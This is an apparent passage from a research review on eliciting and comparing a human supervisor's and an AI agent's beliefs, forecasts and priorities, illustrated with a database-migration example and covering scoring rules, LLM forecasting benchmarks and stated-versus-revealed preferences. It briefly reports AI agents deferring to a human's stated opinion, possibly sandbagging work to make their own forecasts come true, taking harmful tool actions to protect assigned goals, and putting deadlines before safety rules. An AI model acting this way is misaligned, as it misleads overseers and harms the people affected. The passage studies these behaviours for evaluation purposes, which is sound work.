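Every model predicted guides' next type of action perfectly, because guides could only send messages. Followers could also draw, erase, undo or start again, and their actions were harder to predict. The six models were right 44–59% of the time. Giving the four untrained models the participant's own labels raised their accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. The test data came from only six sessions, so small differences between models mean little. The labels also show only how someone's understanding changed during one task, not what that person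 would expect on a different map.

### When one of the raters is an AI agent

In 2022, Andrews and colleagues wrote that an AI system couldn't easily fill in a rating scale or sit for an interview, and that no study had yet collected measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the mental models instead of eliciting them. In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) varied how correct the task models were and how complete the team models were, then measured the effects on joint decisions. Elicitation is now mostly practical with an agent built on a language model, which will rate 45 pairs of migration steps in seconds, but its ratings may not reflect how it acts.

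Similarity ratings were the best method for predicting process in human teams, but there is some evidence that an AI's ratings may not match its other answers. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and GPT-3 organised 30 concepts (tools and reptiles) using three methods: similarity ratings, lists of features, and choices of which of two words was closer to a third. In people, the distances between concepts under one method accounted for 72–96% of the variation under another. GPT-3's similarity ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in the distances from its feature lists and word choices.

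GPT-3 is very old, and *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found more consistency in language models than in people. The models' explicit statements about what distinguishes one emotion from another correlated with their implicit judgements at up to 0.55, compared with only 0.06 for people. So inconsistency between answers may depend on the model or the subject matter. However, both studies compared answers only with other answers, and a supervisor needs to know about actions.

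*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' answers with their behaviour. Each of 25 models rated 300 statements about its own habits 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The models' self-descriptions were very consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. For guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, the correlation was −0.14. Noise in the human ratings can't explain these results, since it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 or more. An agent's claim that it is careful with live databases therefore deserves little weight, even if the agent repeats it consistently.

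Contreras used rating scales and ordinary chat replies to test whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than other models really are. An agent could judge its own character poorly and still know that indexes come after copying, so this result doesn't show that ratings of migration steps are worthless. Nobody seems to have established whether a network built from an agent's ratings predicts what the agent does.

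An evaluator could test this in rehearsals. The copies that supply the ratings should have the same instructions and notes as the working agent, because its behaviour depends on them as well as on its training. Old notes need particular attention because, as Lindley and colleagues observe, stored plans can persist while their significance changes. For example, a note that permits downtime, written for an overnight migration, could still affect an agent working at 3 pm. The evaluator should also reword the rating questions a few times, since a network that changes with the wording is of little use to the supervisor.

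Then the evaluator could slow the network so that the copying runs late, and count how often the agent takes the database offline. A second agent, whose ratings link that step with the final checks, like the supervisor's, would go through the same rehearsals. If the ratings reflect what drives the agents' actions, the first agent should take the database offline more often. If both do it equally often, the supervisor can't work out which one to watch at 5:40 by comparing their ratings with hers.

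## How should forecasts and risks be asked for and scored?

In the migration example, the supervisor put the chance of finishing by 6 pm with a service interruption at 0.10, and the agent put it at 0.05. Those numbers can be compared only if both used the same definition of an interruption, and the question didn't give one.

A better question would be: "Will the migration pass its final checks by 6 pm today, with customers unable to log in for at least 60 seconds in a row at some point after 3 pm, according to the login monitor?" This defines the event, sets a deadline and names the record that will settle the answer. It still needs some details, such as what to do if the monitor goes down. Forecasting tournaments work the same way. In the one that *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) describes, human experts write the questions and specify what counts as each outcome.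 Forecasters give a yes/no probability for some questions, and probabilities across several options or a range of numbers for others.

Both parties should also get the same information at the same time. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from experts, an online community and AI systems, but warns readers that their dates differ. A gap between two of them may only reflect a week's news. In the migration, an evaluator could give the supervisor and the agent the same page of background at 2:45 and record both answers before either sees the other's. Otherwise the agent may move towards her opinion, as the models in *CheatBench* did, or she may move towards the agent's.

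### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose the supervisor believes the probability is p but reports q. She expects a penalty of (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p:

Expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives:

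Expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first part, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second part is zero when the probability she reports, q, equals the probability she believes, p, and positive otherwise. She therefore gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting what she believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If she believes 0.10 but says 0.30 to look cautious, her expected penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.13.

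The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. These are the penalties for the two forecasts of an interruption:

| | Supervisor (0.10) | Agent (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| **Brier score** | | |
| Interruption | 0.8100 | 0.9025 |
| No interruption | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| **Logarithmic score** | | |
| Interruption | 2.30 | 3.00 |
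| No interruption | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Under both rules, the supervisor scores better if there is an interruption and the agent scores better if there isn't. A single outcome is therefore almost no evidence of who was right. Even if the true probability is 0.10, as the supervisor said, the agent will get the better score nine times out of ten.

Over many migrations the supervisor would score better, but her average advantage on the Brier score would be only 0.0025 per migration, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Her lead would take nearly 600 migrations to reach twice its standard error. The forecasts of a missed deadline (0.30 and 0.10) are further apart, so if she is right about that one, about 84 migrations would be enough. An evaluator with only a dozen rehearsals should ask many questions in each, while remembering that one slow network can affect several of the answers.

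The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for rare, serious risks. Suppose the agent gives data loss a probability of 0.001, the supervisor gives it 0.01, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are nearly the same, 0.998 and 0.980, although the supervisor thought the loss ten times as likely. Their logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 4.6. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) also criticize the Brier score in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, because it puts too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate. But the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of 0 to something that then happens, so a single careless answer can outweigh a year of good ones. The usual fix is to limit answers to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999.

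### Paying people for honest answers

The derivation assumes that the supervisor wants to minimize her expected penalty. If her bonus depends on her score and she dislikes risk, she may prefer to answer closer to 0.5, where the two possible penalties are more alike. Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* addresses this by paying the forecaster a fixed prize if her error is smaller than a randomly drawn number. With squared error and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, her chance of winning is 1 minus her Brier penalty. Because she gets either the prize or nothing, she should answer honestly if she wants the best chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk.

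People don't always answer honestly, though, even when honesty gives them the best chance of winning a prize. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report it for a chance to win $8. All the students heard that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning, and one group also saw exactly how each answer would change that chance. In that group, 41.5% of the answers were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see those details. The informed group's false answers also tended to err towards 50%.

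The supervisor would face the same temptation. If she believes 0.10 and reports it, she has a 19% chance of the prize if there is an interruption and a 99% chance if there isn't, or 91% overall. If she reports 0.20 instead, those chances become 36% and 96%, or 90% overall. Many people would be attracted to nearly doubling their chance of winning if there is an interruption while lowering their overall chance by one percentage point. When Danz and colleagues gave students a calculator that worked out the overall chance, false answers fell to 32.5%, still well above the rate for those who saw no figures.

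*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original data rather than testing new people. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule with asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy. Online participants found the rule harder and made larger errors under it. However, Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-designed incentives worked better than none, so payment may still help in a laboratory. A sensible compromise is to use a proper rule, tell people that honesty pays best and offer the formula to anyone who wants it. Only one of the 60 students in the uninformed group asked for it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such assurances about honesty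 "the intimidation method" and points out that they are deceptive if honesty doesn't pay best.

Rewarding accurate forecasts creates a further problem if the forecaster can affect the outcome. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, study when a researcher can reward truthful reports without distorting the choice that the reports are about. The supervisor can stop the agent, so if she earns a bonus for accuracy and has forecast an interruption, she has a reason to cause one. The agent has even more control. If its developers reward it in training for accurate forecasts about its own jobs, it could predict a late finish and then work slowly. It seems safer to reward neither of them for forecasts of events they control, or to score forecasts from a copy of the agent that isn't doing the work.

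### Getting a probability from a language model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a number. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, publishes the prompt that its own forecasting bots use for yes/no questions. The prompt gives the model the question, some background, the resolution criteria, a news summary and the date. Before answering with a percentage, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes".

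An evaluator can also ask the agent the same question many times. Twenty copies of the agent might give answers between 0.02 and 0.15, with a median of 0.05. Metaculus uses the median when it combines yes/no forecasts from several bots. The spread shows how unstable the agent's answer is, which is different from how uncertain the event is. If all twenty copies answered 0.50, the spread would be zero, but the forecast would still be as uncertain as a yes/no forecast can be.

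Counting yes/no answers is riskier. If each of twenty copies of the agent assigns a probability of 0.60 to a clean finish and must say whether it will happen, all twenty may reasonably say yes, and the evaluator would then record a probability of 1.

Token probabilities provide a forecast without asking the model for a number. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. If the model must answer in one word and gives "yes" 0.04 and "no" 0.76, with the rest on other words, the implied probability of "yes" is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76), or 0.05. Not every company lets customers see these probabilities. They are also less informative when a model reasons in writing before answering. Once the reasoning has concluded that there will be no interruption, "no" will get nearly all the probability, even if the argument was weak.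 Later training can also make the probabilities less reliable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on exam questions before it was trained as a chat assistant, but not afterwards.

Developers can also train a model by having it forecast thousands of events and rewarding it according to its Brier or logarithmic score. Over time, it should learn to state probabilities that match how often things happen. Few companies have records of thousands of database migrations, so the training questions would mostly be about other things. Paleka and colleagues warn that the order of the questions also matters, because a model that has already learned who won an election can infer a lot about who won the primaries.

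### How wording and order change the answer

Irrelevant numbers and the wording of a question can shift people's estimates. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. People also tend to give an event a higher probability when the question lists ways it could happen. If the supervisor hears "an interruption caused by a network fault, a locked table or the agent taking the database offline", she will probably give a probability above 0.10.

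Prompts for language models also contain hints. The Metaculus prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is reasonable advice about treaties and elections, but in a migration the status quo is that the database stays on the old server, so an agent that took the advice literally would be too pessimistic about finishing. The prompt also has the model describe the "no" scenario before the "yes" scenario, and reversing the order might change the answer.

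An evaluator can measure these effects directly in a model. Half of the copies could get the scenarios in one order and half in the other. Within each half, some could forecast the probability of an interruption and others the probability of no interruption. If the median is 0.05 for an interruption and 0.88 for no interruption, the two add up to 0.93 instead of 1, so the wording has moved the answers by about as much as the gap between the supervisor and the agent. The supervisor can't answer four versions of the same question afresh, so she should get the most neutral one.

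### Finding risks that nobody listed

Scoring rules can only score risks that somebody thought to ask about. To find others, the psychologist Gary Klein recommends a pre-mortem. Before the work begins, the organiser announces that the plan has failed and asks everyone to write down why, separately, and then read out their reasons. For the migration, the organiser might say, "It is 8 pm, and the migration has gone badly wrong. What happened?" The supervisor might write that the agent followed an out-of-date note, while copies of the agent mention a nightly backup that locks the tables. The organiser can then turn each new reason into a question to be answered with a probability.

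The evidence for pre-mortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein has written that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 study he cited, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, measured how many reasons people gave and what kind, not whether the reasons were correct. Treating the outcome as certain produced more reasons, while imagining it from the future made little difference by itself. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that a pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it did. These studies provide some evidence that people think of more reasons and become less confident, but they don't establish that people find the problem that later occurs.

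The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Mark Burgman and colleagues developed for groups of experts, covers probabilities as well as reasons. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses why they differ, which is when overlooked risks tend to come up. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser averages these second estimates.

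IDEA has better evidence than the pre-mortem. Its developers tested it in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence, and second estimates were generally more accurate than first ones. However, the groups in that test were all people. If the supervisor and the agent used the protocol, the agent might change its second answer simply because she disagreed. An evaluator who wants to know how far apart they were should keep the first answers, since the average of 0.075 doesn't show the gap.

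### How do AI forecasters compare with the best people?

The best AI systems have recently become about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

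The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, so the institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters who made them worked mostly alone and updated very little, although discussion and revision are essential to how superforecasters normally work. The objection is fair, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

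Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. Its scores compare a team of the ten best bots with the professionals, and zero means equal accuracy. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, and the difference between the bots and the professionals was far from significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. People and bots compete openly in the Metaculus Cup, where de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, counted bots in five of the top ten places in August (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

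A good score doesn't always mean independent judgement. On ForecastBench's market questions, the superforecasters and many of the AI systems could see a recent market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who only copied this price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than copying it would have scored. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. The superforecasters (75.6) and Cassi's system (76.6) did better, though neither lead is conclusive after allowing for the number of entries tested. An agent that sees the supervisor's forecast before giving its own could likewise look well informed by copying it.

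### When the answer leaks

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often test AI forecasters on past questions and try to hide everything published since. Hiding it all is difficult. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each of 393 questions opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One such page was a 2016 article with a link in its margin to news of a 2023 missile launch.

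They then had a model forecast 93 questions for which such a page existed. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. With pages that gave strong hints or the answer itself, it scored 0.108, which would have looked like excellent forecasting to someone who didn't know about the leak.

The choice of question can leak the answer too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because the examiner already knows the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, if an evaluator picks only old migrations that have an incident report, the agent may guess that something went wrong without seeing the report.

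They also describe a way to do well in a contest without forecasting well. If many questions depend on one election, a model can bet everything on one candidate and will either come near the top or fail badly. An honest forecast has a better expected score but less chance of coming first. So an evaluator who picks the agent that scores best on a few rehearsals may pick one that gambled and got lucky, even with a proper scoring rule.

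### From world events to a migration

Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to technical work. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five leading models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the performance of small machine-learning systems. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results. Every model underestimated large effects: when the real effect was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. If agents make similar errors about migrations, their forecasts may be least reliable when something goes badly wrong.

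AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts. At 5:40 the supervisor needs to know how likely the work is to be finished by 6 pm if the agent takes the database offline, and how likely if it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement as AI systems get smarter, but thought the systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters.

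The real migration can settle only one of the supervisor's two questions, because she can't both allow the shutdown and refuse it. The institute is avoiding this problem by using a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. The supervisor could do the same with a rehearsal of the migration by saving it at 5:40, running it once with the database offline and once with it online, and scoring both forecasts.

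## How are priorities and trade-offs drawn out and compared?

Suppose it is 5:40 pm, and the supervisor and the agent agree on every forecast. If the agent takes the database offline, customers can't log in for 20 minutes and the migration finishes at 6 pm. If the database stays online, customers notice nothing and the migration finishes at 7:10. The supervisor would still leave it online because she puts uptime (customers being able to log in) before the deadline, while the agent would take it offline because it puts the deadline first.

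Stated priorities are what someone says matters more, and revealed priorities are inferred from their choices. Some methods only rank goals, while others show how much of one goal a person or an agent would give up for another.

### From a ranking to a set of weights

The quickest method is to ask for a ranking. The supervisor might put data integrity (no lost or damaged records) first, then uptime, the deadline and cost. But the ranking doesn't show how much more uptime matters to her than the deadline.

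An evaluator can instead ask about two goals at a time. Four goals make only six pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five language models about all 2,556 pairs of 72 possible donation recipients. They also had the models rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two orderings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so a direct ranking may be enough if the evaluator only wants the order of a model's preferences.

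On a real job, people choose between specific amounts of downtime and delay, rather than between "uptime" and "the deadline" in general. A conjoint design offers options that differ in several attributes at once. The supervisor might choose between 20 minutes of downtime with a finish at 6 pm, and no downtime with a finish at 7 pm and a $300 overtime bill. After a few dozen such choices, a statistical model can estimate how much weight the supervisor gives each minute of downtime, each minute of lateness and each dollar.

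*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra et al., 2026) used a similar design to study lives instead of migrations. Americans and GPT-5.4 chose between pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this by always picking the more popular option. If 70% of people prefer one life, such a model matches a random person 70% of the time, while two random people match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An agent could therefore be good at predicting what people usually want and still be wrong about its supervisor.

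Evaluators can also infer an agent's weights from its past decisions. Suppose that going offline always causes an interruption and saves the deadline, while staying online leaves a probability p of missing it. A consistent agent goes offline when p times the harm of a missed deadline exceeds the harm of an interruption. If it starts doing so once p passes 0.25, it is treating a missed deadline as four times as bad as an interruption. But if the agent believed the probability was 0.5 at that point, the ratio is only two. The evaluator therefore needs the agent's forecasts to work out its priorities.

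*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to four language models and four medical problems. The models gave the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. Yamin and colleagues then found the relative weights on a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's choices.

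The researchers also asked the models what relative costs they would use. Choices based on these stated costs matched the models' actual decisions only 24–58% of the time, while picking one of the three options at random would match a third of the time. Choices based on the inferred costs matched 61–82% of the time, helped by the fact that those costs were fitted to the same decisions. Even so, the stated costs were clearly poor descriptions of what the models did.

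### Turning choices into a scale

Pairwise choices are often inconsistent, so researchers usually fit a scale to them. The Bradley-Terry model gives each goal a strength, θ, and assumes that goal i beats goal j with this probability:

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

Suppose the agent favours the deadline over uptime in 15 of 20 rehearsals, and uptime over cost in 16 of 20. The deadline is then three times as strong as uptime, and uptime four times as strong as cost, which makes the deadline 12 times as strong as cost. The agent should therefore favour the deadline over cost in about 18 of 20 rehearsals (12/13 of the time). If it does so in only 12, its choices don't fit on one scale, and the evaluator should look for something that differed between the rehearsals.

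Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve with different units. A goal three times as strong as another leads it by 191 points, and one ten times as strong leads by 400. The usual method updates the ratings after every comparison by moving points from the loser to the winner, so the order of the comparisons can affect the result.

Both scales measure how reliably one goal beats another, not how much more it matters. An agent that always favours the deadline when the two goals are nearly tied would choose it 20 times out of 20, and the estimated strength would be infinite.

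A fitted scale can still help predict new decisions. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, had the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compare 14 goals with each other and 18 harms with each other. The fitted orders agreed with 99% of its choices between goals and 98% between harms. They also gave it 252 conflicts in which it could achieve a goal only by doing harm. The two scales together explained about 56% of the variation in its answers to conflicts held back from the fitting.

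### Comparing two rankings

Suppose direct ranking produces these results:

| Rank | Supervisor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data integrity | Data integrity |
| 2 | Uptime | Deadline |
| 3 | Deadline | Uptime |
| 4 | Cost | Cost |

They agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

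τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's rho, the other common rank correlation, uses the difference d between the two ranks of each item:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

Neither number is impressive with four goals. Of the 24 possible rankings, four have a tau of at least 0.67 with the supervisor's, so an agent that ranked the goals at random would do this well one time in six.

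Tau also doesn't show which pair is reversed. If the agent had swapped data integrity and uptime, tau would still be 0.67, but the agent might be willing to damage records to keep customers logged in. The evaluator should therefore tell the supervisor which pair is reversed.

The supervisor and the agent can disagree seriously even when tau is 1. Suppose both now rank uptime above the deadline, meaning that they consider a minute of downtime worse than a minute of lateness. The supervisor would accept up to six minutes of lateness to avoid one minute of downtime, and the agent would accept up to two. At 5:40, taking the database offline would cause 20 minutes of downtime but avoid 70 minutes of lateness. To the supervisor, that downtime is as bad as 120 minutes of lateness, so she leaves the database online. To the agent, it is as bad as 40, so the agent takes the database offline. Only a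 method that includes amounts can detect this difference in exchange rates.

### What people say and what they choose

Social scientists studied the gap between people's stated and revealed preferences long before researchers looked for it in language models. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) summarises that work as showing that what people say tends to reflect their ideals, intentions and what is socially acceptable, while their choices also reflect constraints and trade-offs. For example, the supervisor may say that uptime always comes first but have approved three daytime outages last year. Those approvals may not reflect her true priorities either, because her manager may have insisted on them.

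Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI system predicts people's choices better from their earlier choices or from their written instructions. They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. Everyone then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of these from a person's earlier choices and 71% from the person's instructions. Given only two earlier choices, it predicted as well as it did from the instructions.

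The average gap is small, and about a quarter of the participants did better with instructions. But when participants had to pick a method, they didn't pick the one that worked better for them significantly more often than chance. Instructions written by an AI system from the same information worked about as well as the choices, so the problem seems to be that people find it hard to put their preferences into words. In the migration, it would make sense to get both a ranking and a few concrete choices from the supervisor, and to ask her about any conflict between them.

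The gap was largest for people whose choices broke the usual rules of consistency. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky (1979), 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both probabilities were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The ratio between the probabilities is the same in both questions, so if people maximise expected value, no fixed personal values for the two prizes can explain both preferences.

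Psychologists say that people partly construct their preferences about trade-offs when someone asks, and that the form of the question influences the answer. In 1988 Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes. One would leave 500 deaths a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme.

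The form of the question can especially affect the exchange rate a person gives between two priorities. The supervisor may seem to care a lot about uptime when she chooses between complete packages, but much less when she has to say how many minutes of lateness would make up for 20 minutes of downtime. An evaluator should at least ask her and the agent the question in the same form.

Language models also respond to the form of a question. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product over an ordinary one when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practical use. Yamin and colleagues found that putting a probability in the prompt, even the model's own earlier estimate, made models more decisive and less likely to defer. So showing the agent its forecast at 5:40 might make it less likely to stop and ask the supervisor.

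### What language models say and what they choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how much the measured gap in language models depends on the answers they are allowed to give. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and protection. To get stated priorities, they asked which of two values should generally come first. To get revealed priorities, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions. The values behind the chosen action counted as winners and those behind the rejected action as losers, which produced Elo ratings. They then calculated Spearman's rho between the two rankings:

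| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "it depends" | Must choose | Much higher; about 0.7 for the same model |
| May answer "equal" or "it depends" | May answer "equal" or "it depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

When neutral answers were available, the models gave them to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions, and Mahajan and colleagues left those answers out of the rankings. The 0.7 therefore describes only how well a model's choices match its firm opinions, not whether it does what it says in general. In the last row, so few decisive answers remained that a low correlation may reflect missing data more than a mismatch between what the model says and what it does. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in that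 case.

The ratings can also be skewed because each action usually stands for several values, so a value can gain points just by appearing alongside a popular one. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, reduced this problem with a rating system designed for team games, which estimates each member's contribution. They still found only weak correlations between the priorities five small models showed in short answers and in long ones.

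The supervisor and the agent should each be able to answer "it depends" and then be asked what it depends on. Without that option, the reversed pair in their rankings could be a firm disagreement, or both could see the choice as nearly a tie and have picked different sides because they had to pick one.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether a model follows its stated values better if it reasons about them first. They used 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. A model first classified each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, as one to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. It then wrote one reply straight away and another after four steps of reasoning. An AI judge identified the values in the texts, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how well each reply matched the model's stated values.

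GPT-4o, an old model, scored 0.45 without reasoning and 0.42 with it. Random labels would have scored about 0.30. Reasoning also lowered the scores of two small open models in a test on about 500 situations, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.48 to 0.50. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. It was more likely to keep security and universalism.

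The low scores are partly due to the scoring method. If a model said that a value should be encouraged but didn't mention that value in its reply, this counted as a mismatch, though good advice rarely covers ten values. The judge also agreed only moderately well with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The comparison between quick and reasoned replies is more convincing because both were scored the same way, but the differences are small.

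An agent's priorities may also change when it acts instead of answering questions. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks with tools, and the two formats produced strikingly different priorities. Jaipersaud and Creager found that Qwen chose the harmful option in 38% of cases when it picked a label, 48% when it described its next action and 74% when it had to call a tool. When it first had to find the facts in a simulated mailbox, the figure was only 3%, mostly because it never reached a decision. An evaluator who saw only the 3% might wrongly conclude that Qwen had refused.

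### When stated priorities do predict choices

In some settings, a model's stated priorities strongly predict its choices. When Slama and colleagues asked the same five models which recipient a user should donate to, the advice correlated with the models' stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when they preferred the recipients less. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences. However, this is an easy test because the advice question is very similar to the preference question.

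The link between preferences and quality of work was much weaker. When correct answers in a reading test would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point in the clearer case. In longer tasks with tools, preferences made no detectable difference, although the test was too small to rule out a minor one. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) got a similar result with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Fitted rankings predicted 94% of the models' choices between outcomes. But when good writing would supposedly bring about an outcome, judges preferred text written for a high-ranked outcome to text written for a low-ranked one only 51% of the time. Text from models that were simply urged to do well won 77% of comparisons.

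The agent's ranking may still matter at 5:40, because these results are about whether a preferred reward makes a model work better, whereas the agent has to choose between two goals. Jaipersaud and Creager's evidence is closer to the agent's situation. They inserted a one-letter answer into the conversation as if Qwen had given it, then told Qwen to act. Qwen called the harmful tool 98% of the time when the letter stood for the harmful option, compared with 3% when it stood for refusal. But the letter didn't necessarily match Qwen's own preference, so Qwen may simply have been following what was already written.

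Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, separated these possibilities better. They asked 11 models about specific attitudes and intentions, such as playing a card game carefully, and then had them do the task. Within one conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across three tasks, close to the 0.47 typical between people's intentions and behaviour. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost none of the models' behaviour, and they predict people's behaviour only weakly too. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell sharply for sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), where behaviour depended heavily on the prompt.

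So the evaluator should ask about this database and this deadline, not whether the agent is "careful". As with forecasts, the evaluator should put the question to a copy of the agent. The copy should face the choice under realistic time pressure, because an agent that ranks data integrity first at 2:45 might not act that way at 5:40. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that deadlines and scarce resources lead agents to put finishing a task before safety rules.

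If the comparison reveals a disagreement, giving the agent the supervisor's ranking may not be enough to resolve it. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values in its instructions and told it to follow the order strictly. This often made the model's revealed priorities match its stated ones less closely. Yamin and colleagues instead specified how bad each kind of error would be, and the models' choices usually moved in the right direction, though some went too far and a minority moved the wrong way. The supervisor would probably do better to give the agent a rule for the case she cares about, such as "don't take the database offline before 8 pm without asking me", and rehearse that case to check that the agent follows it.

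## How is the distance between two sets of expectations calculated?

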